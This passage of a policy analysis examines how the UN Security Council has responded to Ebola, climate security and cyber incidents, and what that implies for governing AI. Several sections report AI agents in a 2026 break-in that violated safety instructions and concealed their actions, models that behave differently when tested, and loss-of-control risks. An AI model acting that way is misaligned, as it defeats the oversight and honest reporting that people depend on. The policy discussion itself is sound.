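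The Council would have the best chance of repeating its response to Ebola if it asked for help without assigning blame. Suppose that an AI agent disabled hospitals and power stations in several poor neighbouring countries, and their governments asked the UN for assistance. Members could call for engineers, generators and emergency software repairs, and ask technology companies to keep essential services running, as they asked airlines to keep flying during the Ebola outbreak. These countries would benefit, and no permanent member would have to admit anything. But members could probably agree on such a text only if it did not mention the agent's developer, so it would do little to prevent a second attack.

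## The vetoed climate resolution of 2021 and the test of future risk

Council members called Ebola a threat when cases were doubling every three weeks. Seven years later Ireland and Niger, both elected members, asked the Council to prepare for a danger that develops over decades. Their draft resolution on how climate change affects armed conflict (S/2021/990) would have been the first stand-alone thematic resolution on the subject, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). Russia vetoed it on 13 December 2021. Neither Russia nor the two countries that sided with it argued that the harm was too far off.

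### What Ireland and Niger proposed

The text the UN Security Council (2021) voted on has 17 numbered paragraphs, most of them addressed to the UN's own staff. It would have required the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risk "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict, and to check, without extra money, that peacekeeping staff had suitable training. He would also have had to report within 24 months on how climate change affected security in the countries and regions already on the Council's agenda. The text would have encouraged UN missions to consider climate within their existing mandates and to create specialist posts like the one in Somalia.

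The draft resolution would not have required any government to cut emissions, pay anyone or admit a mission. It did not invoke Chapter VII, although the UN press release *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* says that the Council was acting under it. Nor did the draft call climate change a threat to the peace. Its preamble described the effects of climate change as "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability", which is milder than the Ebola finding. The preamble also acknowledged the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and the Paris Agreement as the primary forums for negotiating the world's response.

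Twelve members voted for the draft resolution, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained, according to the UN Security Council's official record, *8926th meeting* (2021). India had no veto, so only Russia's vote blocked the resolution. *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), mistakenly lists India as abstaining.

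The draft had 113 co-sponsors, among them the United States and the United Kingdom. France, Kenya and Viet Nam voted for it without co-sponsoring it. Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, reports that France feared a Russian veto would set back the Council's discussions of the subject. Kenya's ambassador had wanted a consensus and said the opponents had made important arguments that the text could have included.

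Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, presented the draft as a modest first step. She called climate change "a crisis of today, not only of tomorrow" and said that the data linking it to insecurity were compelling but that the Council needed a way to collect and consider them. Niger's ambassador said his country lived with the connection every day, and denied ever having treated climate as the only cause of violence. The United Nations reported that speakers at an open debate four days earlier had warned that the people most exposed to climate change were also the most exposed to terrorist recruitment.

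Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected to "a generic, automatic connection" between climate change and international security. He argued that instability had different causes in each country, that focusing on climate would distract the Council from those causes, and that briefly trained peacekeepers could not do serious climate research. He also called the approach a ticking time bomb. He said climate change affects the whole world, so anyone could use it as a pretext to put almost any country on the Council's agenda.

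India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, asked what states could do under the resolution that they could not do under the UNFCCC. All countries take part in that process and decide by consensus. He said a few states would decide in the Council, and many of them were the main historical emitters. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accepted that climate change could affect peace but said the mechanism was "far from clear". He complained that the draft ignored rich countries' duties to cut emissions and help poorer ones.

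The three countries proposed a different resolution that covered only the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and treated climate as one problem among several. Crisis Group thinks Russia may have meant it as a concession to Niger or as a distraction.

### Indirect harm, future harm and the wrong forum

Opponents of Council action on climate argue that the harm is indirect, that it lies in the future, and that another UN body should handle it. These three objections apply to AI to different degrees.

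Climate change seldom causes conflict by itself. A drought may push herders onto farmland, but local politics, policing and the supply of weapons help determine whether anyone is killed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also considers other causes of conflict more influential. Disinformation made with AI also causes harm indirectly, since people have to believe it and then act on it. But an AI agent that shut down a hospital's computers would harm patients fairly directly, as would AI in weapons. When the Council debated new military technology in November 2026, UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) described AI as already assisting in targeting. Loss of control over a system that ran a power grid could also do direct damage, though experts disagree, mainly about whether such a loss of control will ever happen.

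The three opponents of the climate draft barely used arguments about the future. Nebenzia said the world was already feeling climate change, Tirumurti allowed that it might have worsened conflicts in the Sahel, and Zhang spoke of its serious impact there. The Council itself had been cautious about timing in a 2011 presidential statement, which IIEA's *Climate and security at the UN Security Council* quotes as saying that the effects of climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats". The veto is therefore poor evidence that members consider future risk outside their mandate.

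This is less encouraging for AI than it may seem. Ireland and Niger could point to current droughts in countries with current wars, and their resolution was still vetoed. A delegation worried about loss of control could cite only the break-ins of 2026, which caused no known casualties, so its opponents could use the argument about timing much more forcefully than anyone could in 2021. That argument would carry some weight against proposals on misuse, and very little against proposals on AI that armies already use.

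The argument for leaving climate to the UNFCCC was serious, because that body had nearly universal membership and three decades of negotiations behind it. Niger's ambassador answered that the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 even though WHO existed. It is harder to claim that a competent body is already handling AI, because the General Assembly's Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel are new and neither can negotiate binding limits.

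Tirumurti's point about representation is stronger for AI than for climate. The two countries where most frontier AI companies are based both have vetoes, while the other 191 UN members would have to accept whatever the Council decided. Those members can vote in the General Assembly, which in 2026 passed a resolution, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions, endorsing an International Court of Justice opinion on states' climate duties. The resolution is not binding, as Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* notes.

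Governments do not consistently apply the objection that the Council is the wrong forum. Zhang warned against treating climate as a security issue, but in the same speech he suggested that the Council use its "unique authority" to monitor whether developed countries kept their climate promises. China's view of the Council's competence seems to have depended partly on whom the Council would supervise. Delegations may well judge the Council's role in AI the same way.

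### The Lake Chad resolution of 2017

Russia and China had voted for climate language four years before the veto. On 31 March 2017 the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2349* (2017), on the violence of Boko Haram and the Islamic State around Lake Chad. Most of it deals with terrorism, human rights, humanitarian aid and the treatment of captured fighters. In paragraph 26, the Council recognized the adverse effects of climate change "among other factors" on the region's stability, through drought, water scarcity and food insecurity. It also said that governments and the UN needed adequate risk assessments and strategies to manage these risks.

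Ireland and Niger used similar wording in 2021, but they wanted the UN and governments to manage climate-related security risks in affected countries generally. In 2017, members already agreed that there was a war, who was fighting it and which four governments needed help. The climate paragraph only added a contributing cause to a crisis they had accepted as the Council's responsibility, and because it covered one lake basin, nobody could use it to put an unrelated country on the agenda.

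The paragraph had limited effect at first. That September, Sweden's ambassador complained that the Secretary-General's report on the region contained no follow-up on climate, according to SIPRI. Members have since taken up the subject informally. Building Trust's *Slovenia on the UN Security Council* reports that an expert group of interested Council members visited Nigeria in 2024 and Chad in December 2025. The delegation to Chad came from eight countries, including France and the United Kingdom but not China, Russia or the United States.

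A delegation could follow this example by proposing that a resolution about a particular war include a paragraph on AI-assisted targeting or fabricated videos. Loss of control is harder to address this way because nobody knows where it would happen. A paragraph about one conflict would also do little to change how developers elsewhere test their agents.

### Climate language in 2025 and 2026

Just after the veto, two researchers writing for SIPRI predicted that it would delay thematic recognition by "another year or two". In November 2025, the 2011 presidential statement was still the Council's only thematic product on climate and security, according to Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025). The Council did address the subject in decisions about individual countries, and DIIS counts 11 UN missions that reflect it.

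The United States later changed sides. In 2021 its ambassador had called the climate crisis "a security crisis" and condemned the veto. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". At a Council meeting that November, the American delegate wanted the UN to go "back to basics", according to the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*. Russia's delegate said the links between climate and conflict lacked scientific backing. China's delegate was willing to examine them case by case in conflicts already on the agenda, making China more accommodating than the United States.

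The change showed in the yearly renewals of peacekeeping mandates. The United States drafts the Council's texts on South Sudan, and in spring 2025 it replaced references to climate change with "environmental change" or "natural disasters". It restored the old wording after European, African and other members objected, according to Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2025).

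Supporters of the climate language did worse in 2026. In the Cyprus mandate renewal that the United Kingdom drafted in January, a mention of the adverse impacts of climate change became "adverse environmental impacts", apparently at American request (Security Council Report, *Cyprus*, 2026). In April, the United States kept "environmental change, flooding and drought" in the South Sudan resolution despite renewed objections, according to Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2026). The resolution passed with 13 votes. Colombia's delegate said that leaving out climate and security would not remove the reality on the ground (United Nations, 2026).

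Support outside the Council remains broad. More than 80 states belong to a group of friends of the issue, according to UNDP's *CSM 2025 progress report* (2026), and the United Kingdom appointed a climate security envoy in November 2026, as ABC News' *UK names a climate security envoy as island leaders warn* (2026) reported. But this support has not protected the wording from a determined permanent member, which gets a new chance to challenge it whenever a text comes up for annual renewal. A stand-alone resolution is worth wanting because it normally has no expiry date, but DIIS advises supporters to defend existing mandates for now.

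DIIS also suggests naming floods, droughts or food shortages instead of climate change in some contexts. A peacekeeping mission can prepare for a flood without agreement on its cause. In 2021, Zhang had called such problems more direct causes of conflict, and the American wording of 2026 names two of them.

Diplomats could treat AI the same way, by asking states to protect hospitals from cyber intrusions without mentioning who or what was responsible. They already softened a related term in the South Sudan mandate in 2025, replacing "misinformation and disinformation" with "false and falsified information". But a text on loss of control written this way would leave out the AI system, so it would give no reason to ask developers to do anything.

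### Two kinds of uncertainty

Scientists have measured global warming and sea level rise for decades, and they understand the physical causes well. They can estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will produce, but they are much less sure how a particular society will respond to a failed harvest or a dry well. The climate mostly changes slowly enough for governments to collect more data and revise their plans.

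With loss of control, the uncertainty begins earlier, because experts disagree about whether and when AI systems will become able and inclined to evade correction on a large scale. The probability of a catastrophe cannot be calculated from a count of break-ins like those of 2026, and there is no long record of comparable events to use instead.

It could also happen quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face was over in days, whereas the Council took months to agree on a text about COVID-19. It might also be irreversible if a system copied itself to more computers than anyone could find. Parts of climate change, such as the loss of species, are irreversible too, but governments have had decades of warning about them.

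The missing probability matters because it can determine whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose an accident would cost 1,000 times as much as a precaution that reliably prevents it. The precaution is then worth its cost if the chance of the accident is higher than 1 in 1,000. An adviser who puts the chance at 1 in 10 will expect a benefit of 100 times the cost, while one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 will expect a benefit of only a hundredth of the cost. Neither can prove the other wrong from the existing record.

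Governments that disagree about the probability of an accident could still agree on a cheaper precaution, such as a reporting rule. If the rule cost a thousandth as much as the original precaution, it would be worth having on either estimate, even if it prevented only one accident in five. Governments therefore need an agreed probability mainly for expensive decisions about AI, such as halting the development of a type of system.

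### Acting before harm occurs

In July 2026, the Council debated early warning and how to practise preventive diplomacy rather than just praise it, according to UN News. Nobody opposes prevention in general, but it is hard to decide how much evidence should be enough to justify preventive action.

Waiting has advantages. Evidence usually improves, and a government that waits avoids paying for precautions against something that never happens. In February 2003 the United States told the Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but many members wanted to give the inspectors more time. An American-led coalition invaded without the Council's authorization and never found the stockpiles, so the members who wanted more proof were right.

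The argument for acting earlier on AI is that waiting for proof works better for slow threats than for fast ones. Council members can watch a gradual danger grow and respond when it becomes serious, but if one arrives within days, they may not all be convinced until the disaster has happened.

Climate change is a poor example of a threat that can wait. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so by the time the damage is obvious, people have already caused much of the warming that will follow. The UNFCCC, the forum Russia and India were defending, itself provides that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Delay was tolerable in 2021 mostly because the draft resolution would have required so little, and UN missions could keep studying floods without it.

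Loss of control might also happen slowly, through a series of worsening incidents that each gave governments time to learn something. The break-ins of 2026 could be the beginning of such a series. But governments can learn from incidents only if they hear about them, and OpenAI told Australia late. The possibility of a slow loss of control is therefore a reason to set up reporting now and leave harsher measures until the reports justify them. A sudden loss of control would also require preparation, because officials would have no time to negotiate whom to call.

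The main reply is that a Council acting on forecasts would have no limit. The danger Nebenzia called a time bomb would be at least as great with AI, because people use it in almost every country. A government could commission an alarming forecast about a rival's AI industry and use it to demand sanctions. If forecasts were enough to justify action, the Council would also have no obvious reason to stop at AI, since people can imagine most powerful technologies causing a catastrophe.

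Yet the Council has acted on forecasts before without losing all restraint. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, although Iran had no nuclear weapon. The case concerned a named state and specific facilities, and international inspectors had reported that they could not confirm the programme was peaceful. Requiring evidence of that kind can limit Council action even when nobody has yet been hurt. The voting rules also limit it. Under those rules the Council could not agree to commission a report on climate change, so it is unlikely to start acting on every forecast.

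However, the voting rules do not protect all countries equally, because most have no veto. These answers therefore rebut Nebenzia's warning about unlimited power better than they rebut Tirumurti's complaint that a few states would decide for everyone else.

The Council could limit action on forecasts by matching each measure to the evidence for it. A plausible forecast could justify a meeting or a request for a report, since both take little effort and are easy to reverse. Documented incidents could justify recommending that states require developers to report such incidents. Binding limits on AI systems would need much more evidence, such as tests showing that a system could cause great harm and that its developer could not reliably stop it. The draft resolution from Ireland and Niger would have met this standard easily, because it asked mostly for information about a risk with decades of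 data behind it, but Russia still vetoed it.

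## Scientific assessments from the WHO, the IPCC and the UN panel on AI

The Security Council has no scientific advisers of its own, so it needs others to judge how good the evidence is if it is to match its measures to that evidence. It relied on WHO for Ebola, and delegates can turn to the IPCC in debates on climate change. The UN has also had a panel of experts on AI since February 2026. Supporters of such bodies hope that an authoritative assessment makes it easier for governments to accept that a new threat is real. The Ebola vote somewhat supports this hope, but three decades of IPCC reports did not prevent the 2021 veto.

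| | WHO | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Coordinates international health work, including the response to outbreaks | Assesses published research on climate change | Assesses published research on AI, except military AI |
| Who chooses the experts | The director-general picks an emergency committee from a standing roster | Governments and observer organizations nominate authors; a bureau that governments elect selects them | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people; the General Assembly appoints them |
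| Do governments approve the text? | Not an emergency declaration | Yes, line by line for the summary | No |
| Speed | Days, once the committee meets | Six to seven years for a full assessment | One report a year, with briefs in between |
| Can it declare an emergency? | Yes | No | No |

### WHO's emergency declaration on Ebola

WHO's power to declare an emergency comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. WHO can also follow up on reports from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources. The director-general consults the affected government and a committee of outside experts, then decides alone, and no government can block the decision. A declaration means an outbreak is extraordinary, endangers other countries and may need a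 coordinated response. It allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which do not bind states.

Guinea reported Ebola to WHO in March 2014, and by June Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the epidemic was out of control. WHO's emergency committee did not meet until 6 August. Margaret Chan, the director-general, declared an international emergency two days later, when WHO had counted 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. In July 2015 an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking called the delay unjustifiable. It blamed poor communication inside WHO and difficult negotiations with the affected countries, among other things. WHO also had reason to fear raising a false alarm, since critics had accused it of exaggerating the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the first for which it declared such an emergency.

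The Council adopted resolution 2177 on Ebola 41 days after WHO declared the outbreak an international emergency. Members urged governments to follow WHO's recommendations, so diplomats did not have to work out their own advice on borders and flights. Figures from WHO Director-General Margaret Chan also gave every delegation the same starting point. But the declaration did not move the Council by itself. The three West African presidents wrote to the UN three weeks after it, and reported deaths had more than doubled by the time of the vote. The declaration's effect on the Council cannot be separated from that of the rising deaths.

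WHO's other declarations suggest that the effect is modest. WHO declared eight international emergencies between 2009 and 2024, but the Council called only one of them, Ebola in 2014, a threat to international peace and security. WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, five months before the Council adopted a resolution on it. By then, WHO had become part of the dispute between the United States and China.

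### What the IPCC found about armed conflict

After an IPCC assessment is written, delegates from the panel's 195 member governments go through its summary for policymakers line by line until they all accept it. A government that has accepted a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as activism. But the procedure is slow, and Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, observes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that it has become harder as climate change has become more politicized.

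The IPCC's sixth assessment, its latest complete one, covers armed conflict in a volume published in February 2022. The IPCC concluded that factors other than climate are the dominant causes of existing violent conflicts within states. It also found that extreme weather had made such conflicts slightly longer, more severe or more frequent in some regions, but that the statistical association was weak. It had medium confidence in both findings. It expected extreme weather, particularly drought, to affect these conflicts increasingly as the world warms.

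Both sides in the Council could quote this accurately. A delegate who wanted a climate resolution could point out that the IPCC sees an effect already and expects a larger one. An opponent could reply that other causes matter more and the Council should spend its time on those. Neither could have quoted the volume in the debate on Ireland and Niger's draft, which Russia vetoed eleven weeks before it came out. The previous assessment, from 2014, was also cautious. It said climate change could raise the risk of civil war indirectly, by worsening poverty and economic shocks.

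A firmer finding would probably not have led to the draft's adoption. It might have answered part of Russia's objection, but India and China were mostly arguing about which international body should act and what countries owe one another, which climate scientists cannot settle. In 2014, by contrast, members mainly needed to know how far Ebola had spread and what would slow it, and WHO could tell them both.

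### The UN panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesize existing research in one annual report and add thematic briefs when they see a need. Their work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

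The consensus of August 2025 did not last to February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, who called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained that the selection was not transparent. Russia and China voted in favour. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the members from more than 2,600 candidates. They include nationals of all five permanent members of the Security Council, and Ukraine abstained because one panel member is Russian.

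The UN panel on AI does not need governments to approve its reports. According to Oweke, developing countries had wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Everyone wanted to protect it from the technology industry, but he notes that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Independence from governments let the panel work quickly, and it published a report on 1 July 2026 after first meeting on 3 March. But no government has committed itself to anything in the report, and the United States, which voted against the panel, can easily disown its findings.

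The panel's members concluded that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI systems can do. Their *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act on it. Guterres was blunter, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" (Global Issues, *‘The science is here’*, 2026) and telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel listed several subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including biological attacks by non-state groups. It found that AI was lowering the expertise such an attack requires, but considered the size of the risk poorly understood.

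For the Security Council, the most awkward part of the panel's mandate is that it excludes military AI. The panel left out autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological misuse that concerns the military domain. *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, a separate Assembly resolution, excludes civilian AI. This division is more workable in diplomacy than in an investigation. If an AI agent broke into a power grid, it might belong to an army, a criminal or a company that had lost track of it, and nobody might know which for weeks. The panel could hardly assess such a case without approaching the limits of its mandate.

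### The September 2026 brief on AI agents

The panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, two days before the Council met on frontier AI. It is about the break-in at Hugging Face and "misaligned" agents, meaning agents whose goals conflict with what people intended. The members relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

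According to the panel, loss of control requires an AI system with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that violate safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

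The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security", because failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognize every pattern. Collective security is the usual name for the system the Security Council exists to run, in which states respond together to a threat to any of them. A delegation could quote the phrase, but the panel offered it tentatively and made no recommendation to the Council or anyone else.

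Two days later, Bengio briefed the Council and made recommendations that the panel's mandate would not have allowed it to make. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* calls for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and an agreement that nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Chan also combined figures with appeals for help in 2014, but her job included advising governments what to do. A government that opposes licensing could use Bengio's speech to question the neutrality of the panel he co-chairs. His defenders can reply that a scientist who believes the danger is severe ought to say so, and that 39 other people share responsibility for the panel's work.

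Other critics reject the panel's whole approach. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts followed logically. They also object that the panel treats text generated by the agents as evidence of motives. The panel had explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues found passages that went further, including one in which agents "willingly" took a risk to benefit the group.

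This dispute affects the Council's role because, if the break-in was corporate negligence, US courts and regulators could deal with it, and holding OpenAI liable would not require a contested theory of catastrophe. But a company can be negligent and still have built an agent that evades its instructions. Liability also works badly across borders, particularly for a victim who does not know which company's agent was responsible. The critics are most persuasive on the panel's emphasis. The panel started with misalignment, which drew attention to the part of the problem that most interests scientists but is hardest for governments to act on.

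The panel's independence is also in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Even if these links did not affect the panel's findings, they give a government unwilling to act an easy reason to ignore them.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts wrote the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute as its secretariat. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry,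 Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) points out. It covers frontier risks at greater length than the UN panel has so far, but it has no mandate from the General Assembly. The two assessments are not independent confirmations of each other, because the UN panel cites the Safety Report for some of its main points, including the evidence dilemma.

### A measure, company data and an alarm

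Even a panel that everyone trusted would have less evidence than WHO had in 2014, because researchers mostly measure what AI systems can do and seldom the harm they cause. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Nobody has similar data over time for dangerous failures. Safety tests are also becoming less reliable, because a model may have memorized the answers in training or may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers set their own thresholds for withholding a dangerous model, with no common method of evaluation and no outside check.

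The panel also has no right to see the data it most needs, because the General Assembly asked it to synthesize existing research and gave it no power to demand records. Government experts do not have much better access. According to the panel, they mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, whereas independent bodies assess medicines and aircraft to common standards. The Hugging Face case was unusually well documented because the victim had its own forensic record and METR investigated separately. For the Medicare breach, a panel would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI for information.

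WHO's experience suggests that a duty to report helps but does not guarantee good information. Governments had to notify WHO of Ebola, but its information about the outbreak was still poor for months. For AI, national laws would have to place the duty on companies, and most of those laws do not yet exist.

No one can declare an AI emergency. The UN panel can publish a brief, but it took about two months to publish one on the Hugging Face break-in, and a brief does not oblige any government to respond. WHO's criteria for declaring a health emergency could be a starting point for an AI equivalent. The Medicare breach crossed a border but hardly needed a coordinated international response. A fault that let a widely used agent into hospital systems in twenty countries would easily meet the criteria.

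Officials who declared AI emergencies too readily would lose credibility, as WHO feared after the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and those who waited for certainty might repeat the delay in responding to Ebola in 2014. A declaration would usually point to a particular company and could reduce its market value by billions within hours. Unlike a virus, the company would therefore lobby whoever had the power to declare an emergency.

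Article 99 of the UN Charter already allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security. He could attach a brief from the AI panel to a letter invoking the article. This would put the subject before the Council's members, but it could not make them agree. Guterres invoked the article over Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution that followed.

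### Briefings and incident reports for the Council

Council members could hear more from scientists without creating a new institution. The NYU Center on International Cooperation proposes recurring briefings on AI, because the Council has no structured access to technical expertise and no systematic way to use what other UN bodies produce. The AI panel's co-chairs can already update the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Council could invite them to brief it during the same visits. No permanent member could veto an invitation, because invitations are procedural.

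Regular Council briefings by the co-chairs of the UN panel on AI could cause problems. Delegates would ask about military AI, which the co-chairs could not discuss on the panel's behalf. Appearing regularly before a body where five states hold vetoes might also make the panel look like a tool of powerful countries, although the General Assembly created it partly to give every country the same evidence. The American government, which objected to the panel's existence, might object to everything its co-chairs said. The briefings still seem worthwhile, because they would cost little and would probably most help elected members with small missions. The panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The Council could also invite a specialist to the same meeting to cover military AI.

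Proposals for incident reporting are less developed. Bengio asked the Council to support a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, but did not say that the reports should go to the Council. Xinhua reported in November that Guterres wants common methods to evaluate and verify risks, with "credible and independent oversight". The United States and China have made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents, but a bilateral deal gives third countries such as Australia no right to be informed.

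Sending every incident to the Security Council would be a mistake. The Council could not usefully act on a hundred reports of minor intrusions, and companies would report less if each report might start a diplomatic dispute. A technical body could collect the reports, look for patterns and pass on only the few that affected relations between states. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already requires it to notify the Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence, and the agency can also report a country that breaks its nuclear safeguards obligations.

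The AI panel could not take on this role under its present terms. It has no inspectors, no right to companies' data and no instruction to report to the Council. The General Assembly, where the United States has one vote and no veto, may reconsider those terms at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. But the Assembly cannot compel an American company to hand over records, and without new data, a panel with a stronger mandate would have little more to report than it does now.

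## Cyber incidents in Georgia and Lebanon and the test of location

Diplomats who want the Security Council to discuss a danger must decide where to put it on the agenda, and most agenda items are named after a country or region. Ebola was easy to place because it broke out in three neighbouring countries. A cyberattack is harder to place because an attacker in one country can use machines in a second to damage computers in a third, and AI agents can do the same. Location was part of the reason Council members handled a 2019 incident in Georgia very differently from a 2024 incident in Lebanon.

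### A closed discussion of Georgia

On 28 October 2019, hackers hit more than 2,000 Georgian websites and two private television stations, according to RFE/RL. The sites belonged to government bodies, courts, news organizations and companies. There were no known deaths.

Almost four months later, on 20 February 2020, the United States and the United Kingdom joined Georgia in blaming the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the UK government's *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks*, British cyber experts were at least 95 per cent confident in this attribution. A week later, an American diplomat in Vienna named GRU Unit 74455 as responsible in the United States Mission to the OSCE's *Condemnation of Russian Cyber-Attack on Georgia* (2020).

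Georgia wrote to the Council on 21 February, asking other countries to react appropriately but not requesting a meeting. It then sounded out some members in private. According to Security Council Report, members apparently considered an open briefing but chose a closed discussion because of the scale of the attack and wider reservations about meeting in public. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States raised the attack on 5 March under "any other business", a standing item in the Council's closed consultations. A member can usually raise a matter there without the others' agreement, but the discussion leaves no public record.

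ERR News' *Estonia raises cybersecurity issues at UN for first time* describes this as the first official discussion of cybersecurity in its own right. Afterwards, Estonia, the UK and the US told reporters that the GRU had meant to "sow discord and disrupt lives of ordinary Georgian people" (Civil.ge, *At UN Security Council, Estonia, UK, U.S. Condemn Russian Cyberattack on Georgia*, 2020). Russia denied the accusation and said nobody had provided any evidence. The other twelve Council members did not endorse any statement, and the three governments could have made theirs without the Council.

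### A public meeting on Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, pagers used mainly by members of Hizbullah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded across Lebanon. Handheld radios exploded the next day. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, told the Security Council that the Lebanese health ministry had reported 37 dead, including two children, and more than 3,400 injured (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question*, 2024, verbatim record).

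Lebanon wrote to the Council on 19 September, calling the explosions a large-scale cyberattack and blaming Israel. Algeria, an elected member, requested an urgent meeting, according to the United Nations' *Urgently Calling for Ceasefire, Senior Officials, Speakers Warn Security Council*. The Council met in public on 20 September, three days after the first explosions.

The deaths made the matter urgent, and they happened in a specific country, Lebanon, whose government could speak for the victims. The Council's existing agenda item on the Middle East also helped, as did its peacekeepers in southern Lebanon, whose mandate it had renewed three weeks before. Members adopted the agenda without objection, so they did not first have to agree that cyberattacks were the Council's business. The Georgian incident also had a specific location, but nobody had died in it, and the UN had had no observers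 in the country since 2009, when Russia vetoed an extension of their mission.

An incident may not have to cause deaths for the Council to meet about it. In September 2025 the Council held a public emergency meeting two days after Poland reported that Russian drones had entered its airspace, although they had killed nobody. Physical objects had crossed a border, and Poland had asked outright for a meeting. Georgia might have got further in 2020 if it had also asked outright, since Russia could not have vetoed a meeting.

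The explosions in Lebanon are a weaker precedent for cyberattacks than the Lebanese government's letter suggests. Somebody had hidden explosives in the devices before their owners received them, and a remote signal only set them off. Of the fifteen Council members, only Mozambique called the incident a cyberattack. Several others relied on the laws of war, including a ban on booby traps in harmless-looking objects, so they could condemn the explosions without settling their disagreements about cyberspace. They would probably treat an air strike planned with AI the same way.

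Lebanon's foreign minister, Abdallah Bouhabib, asked members to condemn Israel, but the meeting ended without a decision. The American delegate said his country had played no role in the explosions and blamed Hizbullah and Iran for the wider conflict. Lebanon got a hearing under the existing agenda item, but the permanent members still disagreed.

### Ten years without a text on cybersecurity

Security Council Report counts 23 technology meetings up to the end of 2025, most of them informal. Ten were mainly about cyber threats, and only three of those ten were formal: open debates in June 2021 and June 2024, and a November 2024 briefing on ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. The count covers meetings on general themes, so it leaves out the discussions of Georgia and Lebanon.

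Estonia held the Council presidency in June 2021, and Security Council Report's *June 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021) describes the first open debate as a signature event of that presidency. After the debate, Estonian diplomats approached members one by one to seek support for a draft presidential statement. The draft expressed concern about the malicious use of information technology, noted that existing international law applied to states' use of it, and recognized the General Assembly's work on the subject.

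Members generally supported these aims but disagreed on two points. One was the language on international law. All five permanent members accept that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States also hold that a cyber operation as destructive as a conventional attack can justify self-defence. Russia says there is no consensus on this, and China urges prudence. Both want a new treaty, so they had reason to be wary of wording that might imply existing rules were enough.

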